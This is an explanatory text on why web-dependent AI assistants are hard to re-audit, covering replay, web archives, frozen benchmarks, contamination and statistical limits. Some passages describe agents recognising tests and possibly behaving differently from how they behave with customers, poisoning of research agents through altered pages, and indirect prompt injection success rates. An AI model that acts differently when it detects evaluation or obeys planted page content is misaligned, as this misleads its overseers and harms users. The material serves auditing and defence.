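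## Can a run be repeated later from records, archives or frozen copies?

Suppose the retailer has a complete record of Wednesday's run, in which the assistant offered the customer a repair although the manufacturer had already recalled her kettle. The auditor may find the mistake just by reading the record. But she may want to run the assistant again, either to check that the recorded answer came from the committed model or to find out whether a correction would have changed it. The web has changed since Wednesday, so she needs a substitute for it, which could be the record itself, copies from a web archive, or a test environment with frozen documents and simulated tools.

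### Replaying a run from its record

The simplest replay covers a single call to the model. The auditor gives the committed model the recorded input and seed, and compares its output with the recorded one. If the provider has also fixed the numerical environment, the two outputs should match exactly, and a mismatch means the record or the model is wrong. The auditor can do this for every call in a long run, because the record contains the input to each one.

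This checks the record, but it doesn't test how the assistant behaves when it chooses its own queries. To test that, the auditor can start the assistant from the customer's question and have a program answer its queries with the recorded replies. The program can answer only recorded queries. If the assistant searched for "kettle leak repair" on Wednesday and now searches for "kettle recall", the program has no reply to return.

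Even a small chance of a difference at each step adds up over a long run. If each of 20 steps repeats its query with probability 0.95, the whole run repeats with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Chance that a step repeats its query | Chance that all 20 steps do | Average number of steps before the first new query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 18.0 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 |
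| 0.80 | 1% | 4.0 |

If the seed and numerical environment are fixed and nothing else changes, each step of a replayed run is almost certain to produce the same query as the original. But auditors often replay a run to test a change, such as a different model or new instructions. The seed doesn't help much then, because a different model or input can lead to different queries.

### How often agents repeat their steps

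Real agents repeat their decisions far more reliably than their queries. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two models three times each on 100 invented cases from financial compliance and data management. The tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so any differences came from the models. The scores below show the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case, excluding the few cases with invalid records.

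| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The scores in the last row are lower than they look, because three completely different runs would still score 33%.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same problem three times, each time using the same four tools in the same order and passing the problem to a human. But in the first run, it searched the history of earlier fixes with different words and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry about 50 similar cases. An auditor with only the record of the first run couldn't replay either of the others, even though all three ended in the same decision.

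In an earlier paper, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the data-management cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. These figures depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs only 43%. An auditor who compares two systems therefore has to run both the same number of times.

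Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, again with tools that gave fixed replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the inputs to those tools. Vague requests lowered input similarity to 0.52. When two runs differed, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps, partly because the tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging about three tool calls.

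Yagubyan found no significant link between varying inputs and failed tasks. Searching for "Alice" instead of "alice" usually makes no difference to the user, but it can stop a replay that requires exact matches. The replay program can ignore such differences, but if it ignores too many, it may return a reply recorded for a different question.

The retailer can avoid much of this by giving the assistant less choice. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, two small models had to use the same four tools in every case, and each repeated its path exactly in all the cases with valid records. The retailer's code could open the manufacturer's recall page for every complaint and insert the model number itself. An auditor could then replay that step reliably, although the assistant might miss a recall that the manufacturer announced elsewhere.

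A replay also can't reveal a call that is missing from the record. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 records, and the repeated runs still matched one another perfectly. Comparing the records with a separate log, kept by the program that ran the tools, revealed all 48 deletions.

### Changing one step

Several recent methods replay a run only up to a chosen step, change something there and let the agent continue. For instance, the auditor could correct the model number in the assistant's search and see whether the advice changes.

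She has to allow for chance. Suppose she corrects the number and continues the run 20 times, and the assistant mentions the recall in 18 of them. If she continues 20 times from the original search, it might still mention the recall in 7, because it sometimes notices its mistake later. The correction would then have raised the success rate from 35% to 90%. *ReplayRCA* (2026) makes this comparison by replaying the agent's original action as a placebo. Before changing anything, it also repeats every recorded action and checks that each reply matches the recorded one byte for byte.

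*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies a similar method to search results. It removes one of the ten documents an agent received at some step and continues the run without it. Repeating this for each document shows which ones influenced the outcome, which a list of citations can't show.

After the change, the agent may need replies that are not in the record. ReplayRCA solves this with a simulated environment that can answer new requests. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses recorded replies up to the chosen step and live ones afterwards, and stops if a request before that step doesn't match the record. For a web search, this would mix recorded results with today's. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) points out that such methods depend on restoring the tools to their exact earlier state, and that live services need isolation or an emulator.

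It is often unclear how well a replay restored the original conditions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares several methods and notes that two of them, Causal Agent Replay and REFLECT, report no measurement of this. Before relying on a replay that changes something, an auditor should check that an unchanged replay still gives the recorded result. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) scores whether a record meets the conditions for a replay, but doesn't call a run replayable until someone has replayed it.

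### Archived pages that change

If the assistant asks for a page that isn't in the record, a web archive may have a copy from about the right time. The best known, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, lets anyone look up earlier versions of a page. Someone who disputes an answer may question whether the copy has been altered, and a hash seems the obvious way to check.

Aturban, Klein and colleagues, in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), tested whether archived pages stay the same, using 16,627 pages from 17 public archives. They downloaded each page 39 times between 16 November 2017 and 11 January 2019, each time calculating a hash from all its parts, including images and style sheets. Those dates span 422 days, although the abstract gives the period as 442. An archived page should never change, so they expected each page's 39 hashes to be identical.

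| Result over 39 downloads | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same hash | 1,920 | 11.55% |
| More than one hash | 14,707 | 88.45% |
| A different hash every time (included in the row above) | 2,670 | 16.06% |

About 40% of the pages had already produced a second hash by the second download, in the first days of the study. Aturban and colleagues had excluded the archives' own banners and rewritten links from the hashes, since they expected those to change. They found seven types of change:

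| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The set of files on the page | A script chose one of three header images at random |
| A status code | An image was missing one day and available the next |
| A header | An archive declared a different character encoding |
| The address of a file | An archive used a copy of the same image with a different date |
| The content of a file | An anti-spam service disguised email addresses differently each time |
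| Both the address and the content | A request for a page from August 2008 returned a copy from November 2009 |
| No reply | The connection timed out |

The missing image appeared because the first request for the page prompted the archive to fetch the image from the live web. Opening an archived page can therefore change it.

Aturban and colleagues found that the most common type of change was in the set of files, but their method favoured this type because they recorded only one type per comparison and always checked for this one first.

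The overall result probably exaggerates the problem for an AI assistant that reads only a page's main text, because a different header image wouldn't affect its answer. The page from 2008 is more worrying. If an auditor asks the archive for Wednesday's recall notice and gets a copy from the following month, she may blame the assistant for missing a sentence that the manufacturer added later. She should always check the copy's date.

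### Stored files and displayed pages

Web archives save a website's responses in files that don't need to change, so ordinary hashes work well for them. But most archives don't let the public download these files. Visitors receive a page that the archive's software assembles on request. The software redirects links to the archive, adds a banner and looks for the copy of each image saved closest in time to the main page. The assembled page can change whenever the software is updated or another image is archived, even if the original file stays the same.

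The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its stored content, but visitors can't use them to check the page in their browser because the archive's software has altered it. Some archives also offer a version meant to be unaltered, but Aturban and colleagues found that a few of these had been altered too. They conclude that, at a large scale, it can be impossible to distinguish ordinary changes from deliberate tampering.

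In 2018, the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog or with its copies in the Internet Archive. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues argue that repeated checks of the copies by an independent service would have made a stronger case.

They suggest several remedies:

- A hash designed for archives could leave out banners, live content and temporary errors.
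- If a page has a few valid versions, such as the one with three header images, an archive or an outside service could store a hash for each.
- The visitor's browser could receive the stored file, check its hash and only then adapt the links for display.
- An independent observatory could download the same pages from many archives at regular intervals and report sudden changes.

A list of valid hashes wouldn't work for the 16% of pages that gave a new hash every time.

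The retailer can use the saved replies in its run record for pages that its assistant read. But a replay may also need pages the assistant never opened, and only an archive can supply those.

### Pages that archives don't have

An archive may have no copy of a page. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on rebuilt versions of websites from different years. The Wayback Machine had no article pages from the 2001 version of Wikipedia, so the researchers had to infer the design of those pages from the main page.

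News sites are a growing gap in web archives. According to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. began to block the Internet Archive because they feared that AI companies would take training data from it. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States limited the Archive's access. Sandlin's *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (2026) cites a Forbes count of 23 major news sites that block the Archive's crawler. If a local newspaper that blocks the Archive was the first to report a kettle fire, an auditor may be unable to recover the original article after the newspaper edits it.

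Even a perfect archive of pages wouldn't show which of them a search engine would have returned on Wednesday. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents a copy of the web with a cut-off date. In a check of 600 search sessions, only 4 returned content that was too new or impossible to date. But the search slightly favoured papers and software packages that became well known after the cut-off. A similar bias could make the recall notice too easy to find in a replay of Wednesday's search. If many websites linked to the notice in the following weeks, a search engine that uses those links would now rank it higher than it did on Wednesday.

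*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has agents predict events using only information available at an earlier date. An archive made before that date can't contain later information, but it holds only the pages someone collected. The live web has far more pages, but the researchers have to screen each one for later information. They therefore take up to half of the search results from the archive and up to half from the live web.

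### Tests on frozen documents

An auditor can compare systems without recreating the web as it was on a particular day by giving them all the same questions and the same frozen collection of documents. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 difficult questions that agents answer by searching the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, pairs 830 of them with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

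The researchers first gave a model the questions with their answers and had it search for pages that supported each part. Student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking and correcting the evidence. The researchers also added misleading documents, which they found by searching the web for simpler versions of the questions. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 without it.

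This let them change only the search method. They compared BM25, a standard method that matches words, with a search based on the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The table shows the share of correct answers for four models from 2025, as reported in the 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
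| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

With a better search, GPT-5 gained 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4 more than doubled its score. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence directly, so most of its errors when searching came from failing to find documents. If the retailer tested its assistant with the embedding search and then switched to BM25 to save money, the test result would no longer apply, even though the weights and documents still matched their commitments.

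Two laboratories can also confirm that they used the same documents by comparing Merkle roots.

A model's score on frozen documents can differ from its score on the web. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.9% with Google's search, about 10 percentage points lower than with the embedding search on the frozen collection. The collection contains only text, without interactive pages.

### Simulated tools

An agent's tools are harder to freeze than documents because they have to reply to requests nobody has made before. ToolBench, an earlier test, used real online services, so its results varied with their availability. *StableToolBench* (2024) stored earlier replies and replaced the real services with a language model, GPT-4, that imitated them. This made the results much more stable, but GPT-4 was expensive, and the open models of the time were not good enough to replace it.

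*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) instead trained specialised models to imitate more than 7,000 real services. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) assembled a set of real MCP tools, in the hope that a common standard would make them more stable. But many remote servers stopped working during *MCPEvol-Bench*, which suggests that the standard alone isn't enough to keep tools stable.

A simulated tool can answer any query, so a replay can continue when the assistant sends a new one. But the replies are invented. If the auditor wants to know whether the assistant would have found the recall on Wednesday, a simulated search engine could return a convincing notice for a kettle that nobody recalled. Simulated tools are better suited to testing how the assistant reacts to a given reply, such as whether it tells the customer to stop using a recalled kettle.

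### The case for fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that fixed questions are a poor test of searching because agents can answer many of them from memory. The researchers gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without tools, and the best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

They also tested what happens when searches can't find the answer. They removed every document containing evidence from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions without search, but only 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. When an assistant is tested on an incomplete archive, a missing page can likewise lead it to a wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly without searching.

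The researchers' own test has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before they made it. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop is given as 25 to 40 points in the abstract but is about 14 to 36 in the paper's results.

The researchers had people attempt both sets of questions to check whether the new ones were harder. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so memory seems the most likely reason for much of the drop.

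The claim that older tests no longer reliably predict a model's rank is weaker. The correlation between the rankings on the two tests was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.87 for BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, that difference could be partly due to chance.

Later models may learn the answers to new questions in training, so *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses AI agents to write questions from recent facts and retire old ones. It has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and uses no human annotators. But if an assistant scores 60% on the June questions and 50% on the December ones, an auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the assistant got worse or the questions got harder. To find out, she can run the approved version and the current one on the same new questions on the same day, provided the retailer has kept the approved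 version.

To test questions about the retailer's own products without using the live web, she could invent a kettle, write a warranty and a recall notice for it, and add both to a frozen collection. No model can have learned the answers in training, and she can repeat the test with the same documents as long as they stay secret.

### Choosing a test

Which test an auditor needs depends on what she wants to know about the assistant:

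| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Did the recorded input lead to this answer? | Replay of one model call |
| Would a correct model number have changed the advice? | Replay up to the search, then continue in an environment that can answer new queries |
| What did the recall page contain on Wednesday? | The saved reply, or an archived copy with the right date |
| Does the new version find the right documents more often? | Frozen documents |
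| Does the assistant react correctly to a recall notice? | Simulated tools |
| Can it find a recall from last week? | Fresh questions on the live web |

The results of a later test also depend on what the auditor repeats. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web search agents, keeps records of 1,600 runs and distinguishes three ways to check its results. Anyone can recalculate the scores from the saved judgements. Running the AI judges again may give different judgements, because their providers can change the models. Visiting the cited pages again produces new observations, since the pages may have changed or disappeared.

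## Why can behaviour that depends on the open web not be fully re-audited?

Suppose an auditor approved the retailer's assistant in March, after it answered 3,000 test questions on the live web without a serious mistake. In September, a customer complains that it gave her dangerous advice about a recalled kettle, and the auditor has to examine the system again. She may want to explain that answer, repeat the March audit, or estimate how often the assistant will make such mistakes next month. Good records usually let her explain the answer, but they help only partly with repeating the audit and hardly at all with predicting mistakes.

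### Explaining one past answer

A model's old answer may become impossible to explain if it depended on text from other people's servers. Those people may since have changed or deleted the text, and without it nobody can tell why the model answered as it did.

This argument fails if the run record is complete, because the record contains the text that the model received. The auditor can replay the call to the model even if the page is no longer online.

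A record of the text an assistant received doesn't explain why other text was missing. Suppose a retailer's assistant searches the web for a product, and the ten pages returned don't include the product's recall notice. The notice may have been missing from the search company's index, or the company may have ranked it eleventh. To find out, an auditor would need the company's index and ranking software as they were that day, and the retailer can't save those.

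### Repeating the March audit

Suppose the auditor asks the same 3,000 questions again in September and finds 30 serious mistakes. This isn't a true repeat of the March audit, for the following reasons:

1. The March result depended on both the assistant and what the web returned to it.
2. A true repeat needs both again.
3. The retailer can keep the March version of the assistant, but nobody has kept every page and search result that it might ask for.

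Records are enough to check the work done in March. A second auditor can recalculate the scores and replay each call to the model, which would expose a false report. Records are also enough to test a change that takes effect after the last search, such as a new rule for wording the final answer. But if an update changes the assistant's queries, the test needs replies that the records don't contain.

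The auditor can again run both versions on the same day to find out whether the update caused the 30 mistakes. If both versions make them, something outside the assistant has changed. The approved version would then no longer merit approval, even though the retailer had kept all its commitments.

### Limiting future mistakes

Customers care about an approval mainly because of what it implies about later behaviour. This is where the argument against re-auditing is strongest:

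1. Test results support conclusions only about inputs like those in the test.
2. Next month, the assistant will read pages that nobody has written yet.
3. Some of those pages may be unlike anything in the test, and some authors may write them to influence the assistant.

Test results alone therefore can't show the maximum rate at which the assistant will make mistakes. Records don't reduce this problem, because they contain only old pages. The retailer can reduce it by restricting what the assistant reads, or by setting limits that apply regardless of what it reads.

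### What 3,000 tests without a mistake show

The calculation is the same as for random challenges to search proofs. An assistant that makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests. If an assistant passes all 3,000, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.1%. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

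If the assistant makes occasional mistakes, the auditor needs more tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the margin of error and applies it to a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one. For a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 7,700 tests.

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines a failure rate as the probability that a system fails on a demand drawn at random from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of demand occurs in use. In March, the auditor could choose questions like those customers usually ask, but she couldn't test the system on the web as it would be in September.

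Suppose manufacturers start to announce recalls in videos, and by September 2% of the assistant's runs include an automatic transcript of one. None of the 3,000 tests included a transcript, so they leave open the possibility that the assistant fails every time it reads one. The upper limit on its overall failure rate is then

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.098%

or about 2.1%. More tests of the old kind would hardly lower it:

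| Share of runs with a new kind of content | Upper limit after 3,000 clean tests | Upper limit after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 0.60% | 0.51% |
| 2% | 2.10% | 2.01% |
| 10% | 10.09% | 10.01% |

The true rate may be far lower than 2.1%. The auditor may have good reasons to think the assistant can handle transcripts, but those reasons don't come from her tests.

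If the March tests had included a few transcripts, she could have adjusted for their growing share. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests sorting tests into classes and weighting each class by how often it occurs in use. This doesn't work for a class with no tests, because there is no result to weight.

Once she knows about the transcripts, she can test the assistant on them. If it passes 300 tests with transcripts, the limit for such runs falls to about 1.2%, and the overall limit falls to about 0.14%. (Each limit is calculated at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with 95% confidence.) She can extend the tests to new web content in this way, but only after that content has appeared.

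The 3,000 tests may also cover less than they seem to. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked AI research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. If the text on that video's page changed, the agent might get all 11 answers wrong, so the questions are not 11 independent tests.

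### How tests change the web

An audit on the live web can affect the next one. Researchers publish test questions, other people copy them, and agents then find the copies.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI call this search-time contamination (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They gave three search agents from Perplexity the questions from three well-known tests and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the tests from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

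| Test | Share of questions for which an agent found a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |

Han and colleagues report that about 3% of questions were affected. When they blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, accuracy on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point.

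Their experiment with dates matters more for repeated audits. When they excluded web pages newer than each test, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that pages published after the tests had helped the agents, although the filter could miss pages without a date.

The owners of a test can't easily keep open copies off the web. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were available on Hugging Face only to users who had requested access, but some people had uploaded open copies, and some had removed the marker text that helps AI developers keep a test out of their training data. Han and colleagues asked for several copies to be taken down or put behind access controls, and they acknowledge that this may make their study harder to reproduce.

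In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked material from six medical tests in what AI agents found online. They distinguish search results that only point to a test, pages that contain a question or its source, and pages that also contain the answer. Only pages with answers consistently helped Tongyi Deep Research, the agent they studied most closely. It found such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test, but for fewer than 3% of those in MedQA.

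Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from part of Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent answered 24.8% of all 149 questions correctly, but only 20.8% of the 77 without any sign of a leak. The gap could be due to chance, given so few questions, or to a difference in difficulty.

Frequent leaks of test answers don't always make a score misleading. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could have added little to its score.

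Even careful testers miss some cases where a model finds test answers online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company blocks known sources of answers to Humanity's Last Exam, has another model review every transcript, and then has people check the suspicious ones. An improved version of this process later found three cases the original had missed.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its results for BrowseComp, the test of difficult web searches, in a similar way. These scores are for teams of agents working together:

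| Model | Original score | Questions flagged | Still correct with the leaks removed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.81% | 11 | 8 | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.62% | 11 | 5 | 82.07% |

The corrections are small (the second appears in Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.6), but the models hadn't changed. Their scores fell because Anthropic had become better at finding leaks, and its blocklist still covers only those it has found.

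Anthropic also noticed that agents taking the BrowseComp test came across traces of earlier agents' searches. Some shops' websites automatically create permanent public pages from visitors' searches, and the earlier agents had searched these sites. One agent correctly concluded that several AI agents had already worked on the same puzzle.

These pages could reveal an earlier agent's guesses, though they didn't contain the answers. Even an auditor who keeps her questions secret could have this problem. Suppose she invents a kettle for a test in March, and the assistant searches a shop's website for a recall of it. The shop's software may create a page about that search. If she repeats the test in September, the assistant could take the page as evidence that the kettle exists, or as a sign that the question is a test. If it recognises a test, it may behave differently from how it does with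 customers.

Tests that use real events also become weaker when their answers appear online. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describe internet access as a common cause of contaminated tests. They give the example of tests that ask agents to repair old software faults whose solutions are now online. Similarly, a question about a disputed kettle recall becomes much easier after newspapers report how the dispute ended.

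### Content aimed at an approved model

Most of these effects are accidental, but many people also write pages to influence AI systems. Chen and Koudas describe a fast-growing industry that advises companies on getting AI search products to cite their websites. It usually recommends adding things like summaries, lists of questions and answers, and author information. This is ordinary marketing, but it can lead an assistant to read different sources after an audit than it did during the audit.

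An attacker has an advantage over the auditor because the auditor must choose her tests before approving the assistant, while the attacker can choose a web page afterwards. A commitment to the weights even helps the attacker a little, since it guarantees that the model won't change.

Suppose the approved assistant misreads one page in 1,000, and a dealer wants to sell recalled kettles. If the dealer privately tests 3,000 different pages on the assistant, it has a 95% chance of misreading at least one. The dealer then publishes only that page. The assistant still misreads only one ordinary page in 1,000 on average, but it may give the wrong advice to every customer whose search returns the dealer's page.

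Zhang and colleagues measured how much such content can influence three open-source research agents. They simulated short additions to public pages, promoting invented products and businesses. When a search returned an altered page, 38% to 51% of the agents' reports mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, including those that never received the page, the share was about 22% to 37%. On some specialised topics, the agents almost never received the altered page. In a separate test with 460 questions about food supplements, 10% of the reports recommended an invented compound.

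Zhang and colleagues didn't test the attack on commercial agents, because they would have had to publish false information. Their results therefore show that the weakness exists in agents of this kind, but not how common it is in the most widely used products.

Pages can also contain hidden or visible instructions for AI systems, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

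Newer models have replaced both, but even a 0.5% success rate would be a problem if attempts are easy to repeat. With 600 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%.

A competition doesn't show how often people try this in practice. Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found 32% more malicious instructions for AI systems in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were unsophisticated. The archive didn't include the major social networks, so the scan may have missed many more.

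### Restricting what the assistant reads

The retailer could let the assistant read only committed snapshots. The auditor could then repeat her tests on the same documents and inspect new ones before the assistant used them to answer customers. If the retailer replaced 10 documents out of 1,000, she could concentrate on questions that lead the assistant to retrieve those 10. Customers would still ask new questions, so her statistical limit would depend on how well the test questions matched theirs.

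The drawback is that new information has to wait for the next snapshot. If the retailer publishes one every midnight, a recall notice waits 12 hours on average. The assistant also can't find anything the retailer didn't think to include.

A list of approved websites is less strict. It lets the assistant read current pages and keeps out text from most strangers, but the pages can still change after the audit. Zhang and colleagues instead blocked eight sites with user-written content for one agent. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

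They warn that this score may not capture everything the agent lost. A discussion forum may be the first place anyone reports that a kettle caught fire.

Limiting search to approved sources doesn't prevent leaks if those sources contain the test answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search a selected set of sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its searches returned no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions, but the leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed articles.

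OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a restriction of this kind, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's web browsing to cached pages. Its main purpose is to prevent data theft, since an attacker can't receive data through a web request that never leaves OpenAI's network. An auditor can't repeat a test from a cache without a published commitment, but the setting shows that a large provider will accept somewhat older pages for the sake of security.

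### Proving a property for every input

A proof could establish how a model behaves on every possible page, including pages that nobody has written yet. Tests can't check them all, because a model that distinguishes 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different pages of 1,000 tokens. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "The assistant never gives dangerous advice" isn't exact enough until someone defines dangerous advice in mathematical terms.

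Researchers have proved narrower properties of the systems around the model. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a way to filter search results before the model writes its final answer:

1. The model answers the question separately from each page.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and prefers higher-ranked pages if there is a tie.
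4. The model answers the question from that group.

Suppose three pages correctly state that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, and two false pages deny it. The largest group of pages that don't contradict each other contains the three accurate pages, so the system ignores the other two. If the second model never makes a mistake, this works whenever fewer than half of the pages are false.

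Shen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for when the second model is imperfect. If at most a fifth of the pages are false and the second model's error rates are low enough, the chance that a false page gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

The required error rates are hard to achieve. With ten pages, two of them false, the second model must wrongly flag a contradiction in fewer than 1 in 16 pairs of honest answers (about 6%), and the limit falls as the number of pages rises. The model that Shen and colleagues used erred in about 9% of cases on a standard test, though that figure includes other kinds of error. Their experiments suggest that the method works better than earlier ones, but the proof may not apply to the system as they ran it.

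The filter could also discard news. On the morning a kettle is recalled, one page may announce the recall while nine older pages still describe the kettle as safe. The filter would remove the new page because it contradicts the others.

The proof holds only if the number of false pages stays within a limit, and Shen and colleagues say that no defence can be both robust and accurate without such a limit. But an auditor can't check in March how many false pages a search will return in September, so she can't know whether the proof will apply then.

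*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead combines the retrieved passages in a way that limits how far false ones can shift their overall meaning. It also sets a minimum for accuracy, because a system could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to answer. The design deals mainly with false statements, not planted instructions.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The retailer can also accept that some page will eventually mislead the assistant, and limit the damage. Suppose the assistant can request refunds, but ordinary code carries them out. Whatever the assistant reads, the code never pays a customer more than the purchase price, and never pays more than £2,000 a day in total. An auditor can check this code once, and the result stays valid until the retailer changes the code.

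The drawback is that customers with genuine claims may have to wait when many claim at once. If 100 customers claim £40 each on the day of a recall, the claims total £4,000, and half of the customers have to wait for an employee to approve their refunds.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for enforcing such rules at the point where an agent acts. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It also recommends tracking information as it moves through the system. For instance, the retailer could label customers' addresses as private and block any web request that contains one.

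*SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a program without a language model checks every request before carrying it out. The system still prevents the agent from completing some legitimate tasks, though more precise rules might reduce the number.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode shows how much usefulness a provider may have to give up. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables deep research and agent mode, and search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data, not for everyone. It also warns that a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong, and that some ways to steal data may remain.

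For the retailer, wrong answers are the main weakness of this approach. A limit on refunds doesn't stop the assistant from telling a customer that her recalled kettle is safe. The retailer could have its code check every kettle against an official recall list and attach a fixed warning to any match, but that would cover only dangers on the list.

### Testing again on live runs

The auditor can also keep testing after she has approved the assistant, for example by checking a random sample of real conversations from the run records. These records include any new content the assistant has encountered, so if 2% of runs involve video transcripts, about 2% of her sample will too. Reading old records also leaves no new traces on the web.

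Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, and a new web page causes mistakes in 1% of the answers. An auditor who checks 100 answers a day has a 63% chance of finding a mistake on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. By then, about 300 customers have received a wrong answer.

She could find the problem sooner by checking more answers, but at five minutes each, 100 answers take more than eight hours. She could have another model check them first, though the same page might mislead it too. Random samples also tend to miss rare mistakes, as with challenges to search proofs.

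To guard against deliberate attacks, an auditor can hire people to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. Providers and researchers already treat this as continuing work. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that planted instructions aren't a problem that can be solved once. He and Zharmagambetov plan to update their results every quarter through further competitions, because a fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated. But if the auditor tests the assistant only once a quarter, a page that appears the day after a test can mislead customers until the next test, three months later.
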